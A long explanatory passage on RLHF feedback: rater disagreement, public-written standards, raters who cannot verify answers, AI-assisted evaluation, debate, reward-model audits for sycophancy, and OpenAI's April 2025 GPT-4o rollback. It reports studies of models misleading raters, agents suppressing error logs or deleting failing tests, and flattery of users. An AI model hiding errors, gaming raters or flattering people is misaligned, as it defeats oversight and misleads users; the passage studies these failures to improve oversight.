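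A majority vote is easy to explain and suits questions where the minority is probably mistaken. When raters' values differ, it can give the same people their last choice every time. It may also fail to produce a winner, because most raters can prefer A to B, most can prefer B to C, and most can prefer C to A.

A reward model that predicts a distribution gives each output a range of scores instead of one, so developers can see where raters disagree and decide what to do about it. For example, an answer might score 1 for raters who rank it first, 0.5 for those who rank it second and 0 for those who rank it last. If 60% of raters rank answer A first and B second, and the other 40% rank B first and A last, A's scores are all 1 or 0 and average 0.6, while B's are all 0.5 or 1 and average 0.7. A developer who wants to avoid answers that some people hate can compare the lowest scores and choose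 B. One who wants as many people as possible to get their favourite would choose A.

To learn the distribution well, the model needs several verdicts from each identifiable rater, because the same win rate can result from opposed groups or from a slight preference that everyone shares.

Training separate models lets each group have what it wants, but the developer has to decide how to divide users into groups. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians on whether to keep the special privileges of the Bumiputera, a category that includes Malays and indigenous peoples. Respondents were almost evenly split, with 49% for keeping the privileges and 48% for equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% wanted to keep them, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. A single model would hide that difference. But a model for Malay users would not reflect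 the preferences of the roughly one quarter who disagree with the majority, and a user who is both Malay and East Malaysian could reasonably belong to either group.

Learning each user's preferences avoids this problem, although it may increase sycophancy. Separate models are also a poor fit for questions that affect other people. Users who like long answers can have them without affecting anyone else, but a group that wants help writing fake reviews shouldn't get its own model.

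### Asking the public to write the standard

Developers can also consult the public about the standard, and then ask raters only which response better meets it. Raters' own values then matter less, because the raters are applying a decision that other people made.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried this in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI (described by He et al.). About 1,000 American adults proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, submitting over 1,100 statements and casting over 38,000 votes. The organisers kept the statements that had enough support within each of the opinion groups they had identified, and rewrote them in the form that Anthropic's training method needed.

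Each statement received about 35 votes on average. If 60% of 35 people support a statement, true support could plausibly be from 44% to 76%, so many of the individual results must have been quite uncertain.

The organisers also had to make choices that the participants didn't. Some proposals conflicted, such as one for accepting people of all races and religions and another against training AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Another said that an AI must protect its own existence at all costs. The organisers regard that proposal as unserious or harmful, but they also note that the process had no good way to distinguish a joke from a sincere but unpopular opinion. Whoever removes such proposals has a good deal of influence over the result.

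In another experiment, people chose rules for AI without knowing how the rules would affect them personally, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. Participants became more concerned about fairness and more willing to protect whoever would be worst off. The result of a consultation therefore depends on both whom the organisers ask and how they put the question.

Requiring support from every opinion group protects minorities from being outvoted, but it also favours statements that nobody objects to, which are often vague. "Choose the most acceptable response" could pass easily because each group can read its own values into it. Raters would then have to decide what "acceptable" means for the nine-year-old walking to school, and they would probably disagree much as they did before.

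## Judging answers that raters cannot check unaided

Raters can agree on a clear standard and still be unable to tell whether an answer meets it, like the three raters who all chose the fluent answer with the wrong drug dose. Training on such judgments can make the problem worse, because it rewards the policy for any change raters approve of, whether the change removes an error or only makes it harder to notice.

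### What the rater is missing

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to speed up a program, and a rater has to judge the result. The rater may not know enough about databases to see that the new version loses data when two people save at once. A rater who does know enough may have only ten minutes to read 2,000 lines of code. An expert with plenty of time may see only the agent's final message, which doesn't mention that the agent deleted a test that kept failing.

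| What the rater lacks | How to find out | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Have a specialist judge the same material in the same time | Expert raters, reference works, critiques |
| Time | Have the same kind of rater take hours instead of minutes | Longer limits, shorter items, search tools |
| Information about what the system did | Show the same kind of rater a full record of its actions | Logs, better camera angles, feedback on each step |

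It's worth changing the rater's expertise, time and information one at a time, because improving one doesn't make up for a lack of another. The robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object would have fooled even a patient expert, because the video didn't show depth. A full record doesn't help a rater who has no time to read it.

### Confident wording hides factual errors

In an early experiment on this, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first examined which faults lower a text's overall score. One group of crowdworkers looked for ten kinds of error in 900 texts, mostly written by language models, and another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and errors in reporting material from the request lowered it much less.

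The researchers then had models answer in different styles, using instructions hidden from the raters. One instruction told the model to sound cautious and unsure, and another told it to sound authoritative and persuasive. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers for factual errors themselves. Their figures leave out refusals.

| Style of answer | Answers in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
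|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. Rewarding answers with no marked errors would have trained the model to sound sure of itself. The researchers checked only about 50 to 60 answers in each style, so the differences between styles in the last column could be due to chance. But the gap between the two columns for the normal and assertive styles is far too large to be due to chance.

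Lack of time probably explains much of it. The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to look for seven kinds of error in two answers.

Asking about accuracy separately didn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. They seem to have let their general impression of the answer affect every rating. A separate accuracy rating can therefore still reflect how much the rater liked the answer.

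Those models are long out of date, so we can't use this experiment to estimate how often current models make factual errors. But readers tend to trust a confident writer, and better models don't change that.

### A disputed experiment on training for approval

If raters reward confident mistakes, training on their approval might produce more convincing mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the story, but the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.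 They could write and run their own tests.

Reward models trained on human judgements scored the stories. In a pilot, the researchers noticed that people relied on a few simple tests to judge programs, so they rewarded each program for passing the two simplest tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in raters' approval after training | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
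|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct than before. In the first setting, raters' verdicts after training were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers about the stories. Its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed all the raters' tests. The raters weren't slacking, as they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

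The paper became a standard citation for the danger, but its training setup had serious faults. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code and found that the reward models for the story task received none of the story, while the policy received only about the first 482 tokens. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86–88% as lacking enough information to answer the questions. In their rerun, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. It could not learn the right answers, so it could raise its score only by learning to argue well.

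Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the second setting in the table with the full story, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. The original paper's first author told them that the human judges in an earlier experiment hadn't seen the full story either. They reply that those judges had other help.

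The rerun covers one of the three settings, and nobody repeated the human part. In the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense programs, but the critics didn't retrain that model. They don't dispute the incentive and accept that it has caused trouble in released products trained on users' ratings.

So the experiment is now poor evidence that ordinary training makes models more misleading. It still supports the narrower claim that a policy will learn to be persuasive if whatever supplies the reward can't tell right answers from wrong ones. To guard against this, a developer can take 50 prompts before training starts and check whether the policy, the reward model and the raters all have the material they need to find the right answer to each one.

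*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. Empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with selected truths) also became more common. This doesn't show that the misleading language caused the higher ratings, but a developer who tracked only satisfaction would have judged the training a success.

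### How training can reward an agent for hiding an error

Raters with plenty of knowledge and time can still go wrong if they see only part of what an agent did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this case mathematically. Their rater sees a log, forms a belief about what probably happened, and prefers the log with the higher expected value. Ordinary training treats these verdicts as if the rater had seen everything. Even with unlimited comparisons, it therefore finds the policy with the highest apparent value:

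apparent value of a log = sum of (probability the rater gives to each explanation × true value if that explanation is right)

Lang and colleagues compare this policy with the one that is really best, and define two failures.

- Deceptive inflation: the policy makes the rater overestimate the results by more, on average, than the best policy does, and so looks better.
- Overjustification: the policy makes the rater underestimate the results by less, but gets worse results to do so.

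They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the truly best policy doesn't tie with it for looking best. The definitions don't require any intention to deceive.

Their main example is an agent that installs software. It has already installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point, and can now stop or try to install a second package. If the installation works, the total is 11. If it fails and the log shows the error, the total is −4. The agent can also suppress error messages. If we assume a hidden failure is a point worse because the user doesn't find out about it, the total is −5.

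Stopping and hiding a failure both leave a log that shows only the driver. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that a failure was hidden, the log's apparent value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. Suppose the installation works half the time.

| Policy | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Install and log errors | **3.5** | 3.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3.0 | **5.7** |

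An agent that logs its errors would serve the user best, but training selects the one that hides them, because the rater then values each failure at 0.4 instead of −4. With these values, the rater will prefer the agent that logs errors only if they believe that more than five in six of these short logs conceal a failure.

Suppose we tell raters to be more suspicious, and they now think that 90% of short logs hide a failure and that the installation works only 20% of the time.

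| Policy | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | **1.0** | −4.4 |
| Install and log errors | −1.0 | **−1.0** |
| Install and hide errors | −1.8 | −1.3 |

The agent should now stop, but stopping would make it look as if it were hiding something. Training therefore selects an agent that attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to prove otherwise. Lang and colleagues compare this overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to plan the next step.

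It's better to change what the rater sees than how suspicious the rater is, because changing the suspicion only replaces one failure with the other. If the log listed every command, including the one that suppresses errors, the rater could tell a hidden failure from an agent that stopped.

When better logs aren't possible, training could account for what raters believe. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. The correction produced the best policy in three of four cases, though they attributed one of the three to luck. In their example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so a developer can't learn how much the rater minds the suppression from any number of comparisons. With real people, the developer would also have to find out what each rater believes about each log.

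### Giving raters more time and better tools

The obvious remedy is to give raters more time, and a developer can test whether the extra time is worth paying for. One group of raters judges 200 pairs at the usual speed, and a similar group judges the same pairs with no time limit. If the two groups differ on 40 pairs, the true rate of disagreement is probably between 15% and 26%. Some verdicts would differ even without the extra time, so the developer should subtract the rate at which two groups working at the usual speed disagree.

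Extra time doesn't always make people more accurate. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers written by GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. One group also got research guidance from GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in the answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. The participants knew that the model was usually right, and people who expect a claim to be true tend to notice evidence that supports it. GPT-4 is an old model, but people would presumably expect a better one to be right too.

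Tools can have the same weakness. The students who judged Wen and colleagues' programs could run tests, but they mostly wrote simple ones, so a program that handled simple cases looked correct.

The developer therefore has to specify what counts as checking a claim. A rater told only to "verify the facts" can stop at the first page that supports the answer. The developer could instead ask raters to find one source that the model didn't supply and to note what they searched for when trying to disprove the claim. The developer also has to define which sources are good enough, which adds a new standard that raters can disagree about.

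### Hiring raters who know the subject

Giving raters more time helps less when they lack the knowledge to judge an answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) examined code reviews by contractors of the kind who worked on ChatGPT. They were experienced with Python and spent a median of 50 minutes on each task, but sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge that the code required.

The "experts" in Hosking and colleagues' study were the researchers, who knew what they were looking for and worked carefully. The crowdworkers may have done worse because they knew less or because they hurried, so the figures don't show how much expertise alone helps. A developer could test this by planting known errors in some answers and giving specialists and ordinary raters the same time to find them. If the specialists find 70% and the others find 40%, the developer can compare that gain with the difference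 in pay.

Raters are likely to score higher on planted errors than on the errors of a heavily trained model, because people plant errors they can think of, whereas optimisation favours whatever raters miss. The developer should therefore also test raters on real mistakes that earlier raters overlooked.

Using expert raters requires a standard for who counts as an expert on a given item. A pharmacist can judge the cold remedy answers, but a question about paracetamol in pregnancy may need an obstetrician. Even qualified raters can disagree, as MultiPref's pairs of experts did.

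### Letting an AI point out the faults

In assisted evaluation, an AI helps the rater judge another model's output, for example by writing a critique that lists its faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* introduced CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code. CriticGPT caught many more deliberately inserted bugs than human contractors did, and other contractors preferred its critiques to human-written ones.

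A critic like this can help raters even when they don't improve on what it does alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but that a person working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Such results are common. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

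Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this problem with an AI fact-checker, which they used to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models was accurate. In each run, the fact-checker split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times on each sentence. The most common verdict became its answer, and the share of runs that agreed with it became its confidence.

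| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One crowdworker | 75.1% |
| A majority of crowdworkers | 80.6% |
| The AI alone | 87.7% |
| The AI, with unaided people judging the sentences it was unsure of | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

The AI was better overall, but on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, against 71.3% for the majority vote of people. The researchers therefore sent people only those sentences. Judging from the last row of the table, people with the search results and quotations got about 85% of the 280 right, assuming the AI's verdicts on the rest stayed the same.

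One study tested ten forms of AI help for raters. Showing them only evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. As raters gained practice, even evidence alone stopped helping, and the forms that pushed them towards a verdict began to make them less accurate. A developer should therefore keep a group of unaided raters and compare their accuracy with that of aided raters every few months.

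This is good evidence that assistance can improve human verdicts on current models' output, though it has limits. The correct labels came from other, more careful human raters, so the experiment can't show whether the method works on claims that such people can't settle. The researchers also counted "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, so the reported accuracy is lower than people's accuracy when they gave a verdict. People can settle many factual claims with a web search, but not whether a business strategy is sound.

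The developer also has to define a good critique, with rules about which faults matter and how heavily to penalize false alarms. A critic can raise its score by listing fifty trivial faults or inventing serious ones that a rater can't check. Contractors who miss bugs in code can also miss false claims in a critique, so their preference for CriticGPT's critiques is weaker evidence than the count of inserted bugs it caught. Jain and colleagues' method similarly depends on the AI selecting quotations fairly, since a rater who sees three supporting quotations won't know about a contradictory one that the AI left out.

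### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a rater decides which is right. The hope is that each model will expose the other's false claims, so the rater only has to follow the argument. According to Jain and colleagues, earlier trials showed that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, such as the contents of a text that only they have read.

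The method is meant to keep a single persuasive adviser from misleading raters, a danger that seems to grow with the adviser's ability. Recchia and colleagues cite an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which a model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, so their accuracy fell.

Recchia and colleagues tested a simpler version with 192 people, using questions outside most people's knowledge that GPT-4 got right 75% of the time. Everyone could talk to the model freely, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments gave no overall advantage, though it made people more accurate when the model was wrong.

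Small losses on questions the model got right can hide a gain in raters' accuracy on questions it got wrong. If the model is wrong on a quarter of questions, a 12-point gain on those adds only 3 points to overall accuracy, and a 4-point loss on the rest cancels it. For training, however, the questions the model got wrong matter most. A rater who always defers to this model is right 75% of the time but approves all its mistakes, so the rater's verdicts cannot help correct them. Developers should report raters' accuracy separately for right and wrong answers, and compare it with the accuracy of always believing the model.

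That comparison makes one encouraging older result look weaker. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who continued beyond one exchange were less likely to be right. They suspect that participants answered what they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, a strategy that helps less as models become more knowledgeable. Harder questions might also have led to longer conversations, which would produce the same pattern.

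Debate needs its own rules for judging. If one side makes ten claims and the other answers only the three that matter, raters have to know whether the remaining seven count as conceded. The developer also needs evidence that the side arguing for the correct answer wins more often under those rules. The developer can get this evidence by running debates on questions whose answers it knows but the raters don't.

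### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, repeats assistance to help people judge increasingly hard tasks. They train a first model on feedback they can give unaided. That model helps them judge a harder task, and they use their judgments to train a second model, which helps them judge an even harder one. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes each level as relying on feedback from the level below.

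Suppose the final task is to plan a hospital. Nobody can check the whole plan alone, but one model could check the staffing numbers, another the costs, and a third whether the plan meets fire regulations. A person would then use their reports to decide whether the plan is good. People would have trained each model on tasks small enough to judge directly.

Errors can build up along the chain. If a verdict depends on four levels that are each right 95% of the time, and nobody catches the mistakes, all four are right only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people did better with a fact-checker's evidence, which is encouraging for one level. But the method depends on training a stronger helper on the improved verdicts, so that people do better again, and the experiment didn't test this.

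Each helper needs a standard, and so does the method for combining their reports. A hospital plan could pass all three checks and still put the operating theatres a long walk from intensive care, because no helper was assigned to check that distance. *AI Alignment* adds that people would need tools for spotting deceptive behaviour in the models and reward models along the way. Otherwise a helper could mislead the person using it.

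### Judging the process as well as the result

Raters giving outcome feedback judge only the final answer or state, while raters giving process feedback judge the steps that led to it, such as the lines of a proof or the commands in a log. Outcome feedback usually takes less work, and it leaves the system free to find a method that nobody thought of. But it also rewards lucky guesses. A model that always picks the first of two answers will be right about half the time, and whenever it is right, outcome feedback will reward both the answer and any quotation the model invented to support it.

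A rater who judges the steps can reject the invented quotation every time, because searching a story for a quotation takes seconds, while working out the right answer may require reading the whole story. Process feedback is most useful when a step is much easier to check than the conclusion. It can also catch the agent that deleted a failing test, because the deletion is in the log even if the program seems to work.

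It isn't clear how much process feedback improves raters' accuracy. Wen and colleagues asked raters only whether the final answer was correct, and they list finer-grained feedback as something to test. A developer could test this on tasks with known answers. One group of raters would judge final answers and another would judge steps, with the same total time for each group. The developer would then compare how many wrong answers each group approved.

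The record also has to be accurate. A model's written reasoning may leave out what actually determined its answer, and if training rewards reasoning that raters like, it may look better without becoming more accurate. An automatic log is safer than a summary written by the agent. Even an accurate record can distort the agent's behaviour. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent learns to fill the log with details that the user doesn't want, because otherwise the rater may not believe that it did the work.

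Raters then need a standard for a good step. If they insist on the textbook method, they will mark down correct shortcuts. If they accept any step that looks reasonable, they will approve a series of plausible steps that ends in a wrong answer. For the agent that sped up the program, the developer might forbid a few actions, such as deleting tests or suppressing errors, and leave the rest of the method open. Raters could check the log for those actions, but they would still have to test the finished program to find out whether it loses data when two people save at once.

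## Checking what the trained model learned and revising the specification

The reward model's training input usually doesn't include the rater instructions, so the model may learn criteria that the instructions never mention. A developer can catch this by working out which criteria the verdicts reflect and comparing them with the written ones, preferably before training a policy.

### Testing for a suspected bias

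In the simplest audit, the developer picks something they suspect is deciding raters' choices but shouldn't, such as length, a confident tone or agreement with the user, and tests whether it predicts those choices.

Suppose a developer runs this check on 1,000 comparisons. In each one, the user makes a factual claim, and one answer agrees with it while the other disputes it. The instructions put accuracy first. A researcher with plenty of time has looked up whether each user was right.

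| | Comparisons | Raters chose the answer that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| User was right | 700 | 560 (80%) |
| User was wrong | 300 | 135 (45%) |
| All | 1,000 | 695 (69.5%) |

Most of the users in the bottom row were right, so raters should have chosen the answer that agreed with them, even though the result looks like a preference for flattery. The problem is in the middle row, where raters endorsed a false claim 45% of the time. The developer now splits those 300 comparisons by length.

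| User was wrong, and the longer answer was... | Comparisons | Raters chose the answer that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| the one that agreed | 150 | 90 (60%) |
| the one that corrected the user | 150 | 45 (30%) |

Let a be the value of accuracy and l the value of greater length, both on the Bradley-Terry scale. If the two values add, the first row gives l − a = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 and the second gives −l − a = ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85, so l is about 0.63 and a is about 0.22. These verdicts reward length nearly three times as strongly as accuracy, so a policy trained on them could gain more reward by padding a false answer than by correcting it.

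With only 300 comparisons, the true rate behind the 45% could plausibly be from 39% to 51%, so the developer can't be sure that these raters favoured accuracy at all. The effect of length is far too large to be due to chance, but longer answers may explain more, so someone should read a sample of them before calling the effect a bias.

### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) is the best-known early audit of this kind. It used GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each of 15,000 helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected in 2022. GPT-4 compared them on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then gave each feature a weight, as in the two-feature example above. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out verdicts, about as many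 as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the strongest. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters mildly favored agreement, but they also favored truthfulness and many other qualities.

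Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive defence of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure partly reflects how polished the responses were, because the defences were the best of 4,096 attempts and the corrections gave no explanation. When the corrections explained the error, the reward model usually scored them higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the defence higher 45% of the time.

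Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. The model repeated users' mistakes less often when the researchers picked the best of up to 32 answers, but more often during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. It also flattered users before reinforcement learning began, so human comparisons can't have been the only cause.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, October 2026) reports a re-test that separates warranted agreement from flattery. An AI judge decided whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

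| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on answers | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, the preference for agreement is much stronger when the user is right about a fact than when they are wrong about a moral question. On Chatbot Arena, it is strongest for claims that a good answer would challenge. So the common explanation that raters like flattery is too simple, and developers can't assume that a finding from one dataset holds for another.

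The judge matched human labels on about 92% of the items used to check it, which is good but leaves room for error when the differences are this small. Smitha Milli co-wrote both the re-test and the paper that introduced Community Alignment, the dataset that came out best. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on any of the three datasets, so they haven't shown how sycophantic a model trained on each would be.

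### Recovering criteria that nobody thought to test

An audit that tests only for suspected biases will miss any that nobody suspected. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) instead try to recover the criteria from the verdicts. This is the reverse of Constitutional AI, which uses written principles to produce verdicts.

1. A language model reads each pair with its verdict and proposes principles that would explain the choice.
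2. A clustering program groups principles that mean much the same thing.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, voting for one answer or marking the principle as irrelevant.
5. The developer keeps the principles whose votes best match the real verdicts.

The researchers test the resulting list by giving it to a language model and measuring how many of the original verdicts the model reproduces. In one experiment, they reversed every human verdict in a dataset, so that the worse answers counted as winners. The model reproduced 34% of the reversed verdicts without the list and 61% with it. The method had therefore picked up something about the data, since the model mostly favored the original winners without the list.

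On real data it recovered some principles that no sensible developer would write down. "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched about 57% of the verdicts it applied to in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM. A principle of choosing the answer with a numbered list matched 72% in PRISM, but it applied to far fewer pairs.

Findeis and colleagues stress that a principle can match the raters' judgments without being the reason for them, and that quite different lists of principles may fit equally well. These limits matter less than they seem to for an audit of training data, because a reward model can learn to favour overlong answers whether or not any rater meant to favour them.

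In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) convert each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks data down into recurring parts, finds 32 typical differences, about four of which apply to any one pair. A language model describes each difference in words but isn't asked to guess why an answer won. Instead, a regression measures how much each difference changes an answer's chance of winning when length stays the same.

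Before paying any raters, a developer can check that the answers differ in the respects it wants to learn about, because this first step doesn't require the raters' verdicts.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
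| Community Alignment | Stays optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

The last row shows why someone should read the examples behind a number. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that the users hadn't asked about sustainability, so the raters were marking down irrelevant content. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the Community Alignment raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. But a reward model could learn to mark down the topic even when a user asks about it.

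The row above it shows that Community Alignment favors uncritical optimism, even though the re-test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues found almost no preference for agreement in the dataset. An answer can encourage a bad plan without endorsing any particular claim, so a developer who audited only for agreement would have passed this dataset and missed the preference for uncritical optimism, though users sometimes need optimism.

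Chatbot Arena voters' dislike of refusals came largely from pairs in which one answer refused a harmful request and the other complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the verdicts on the 1,000 clearest cases and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its other scores hardly changed. They tested only the reward model, which still got most safety items wrong. The voters probably meant what they chose, although the paper describes the reversal as cleaning the data. A developer who reverses such verdicts is overruling people's preferences and should record that as a policy decision.

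In the researchers' own comparison, their method found more than one and a half times as many reliable preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, including the dislike of refusals, which the older method missed. When used to predict preferences, its features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as a full reward model did. A developer who reads all 32 feature descriptions will therefore see much of what a reward model learns, but not all of it.

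### Checking the reward model itself

An audit of the data shows what a reward model could learn, but the developer also needs to know what it learned and what optimising for that will produce. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds readable features into the reward model, so a developer can list which ones go with a higher score. One such feature responds to calculations and programming, and another to privacy and respect.

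Readable reward weights can reveal a direct conflict with the written standard. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), an AI judge compared answers using Anthropic's constitution, which discourages sycophancy. But when the researchers fitted a reward to its verdicts as a weighted sum of listed behaviours, sycophancy got a positive weight. Their remedy is to fix the sign of each weight in advance, so that the verdicts determine only its size. This doesn't protect against faults missing from the list.

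A small bias can also grow during training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises a formal analysis by Shapira and colleagues of when this happens. At the start of optimisation, the direction depends on the covariance between the behaviour and the reward among the starting policy's own answers. For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, that is

covariance = p(1 − p) × (average score of answers that show it − average score of the rest)

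where p is the share of answers that show it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the policy writes 100 answers to a prompt containing a false claim. The 40 that agree with the claim score 1.2 on average, and the 60 that correct it score 1.0. The covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.048, which is positive, so training will at first make agreement more common. This check is cheap because it needs no new human verdicts, but it doesn't predict what happens after the policy has moved a long way.

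Correcting one bias in a reward model may strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that when a reward model relies on several shortcuts that tend to occur together, such as length and a confident tone, penalising one redirects optimisation to the others. The same paper cites an experiment in which two ways of removing length bias made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. A developer should therefore rerun the whole audit after each repair, including the checks that passed last time.

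### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, it had the right written standard but no test of whether the model met it. The Model Spec already told models not to be sycophantic. This paragraph and the next two draw on OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

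It's easy to see how that could happen. Suppose the main signal takes off 1 point for a flattering answer and users' ratings add 2. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, flattery loses 0.7 points overall. If it has 60%, flattery gains 0.2. (The numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.)

| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
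| A/B tests, in which a small group of users tried the update | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

OpenAI relied on the users' reaction and released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

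OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the effect of the new reward from that of the other changes. Outsiders have offered further explanations, some better supported than others. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog entry named after OpenAI's post, Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting tests and A/B results over the expert testers. This conclusion follows fairly directly from what OpenAI admitted.

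The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the update won its A/B test because people came back to ChatGPT more often, and that management approved it after the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was sycophantic. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. If nobody named the problem, OpenAI needed a better test, but a better test might have changed nothing if management went ahead despite a warning.

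Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) adds that OpenAI had lost many safety staff and cut the time for safety testing in the preceding year. These changes may have contributed, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

OpenAI announced changes in two posts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight and to offer more personalisation. The second listed changes to the launch process.

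- Problems with honesty, reliability or personality can block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the launch process, along with better tests of whether models follow the Model Spec.
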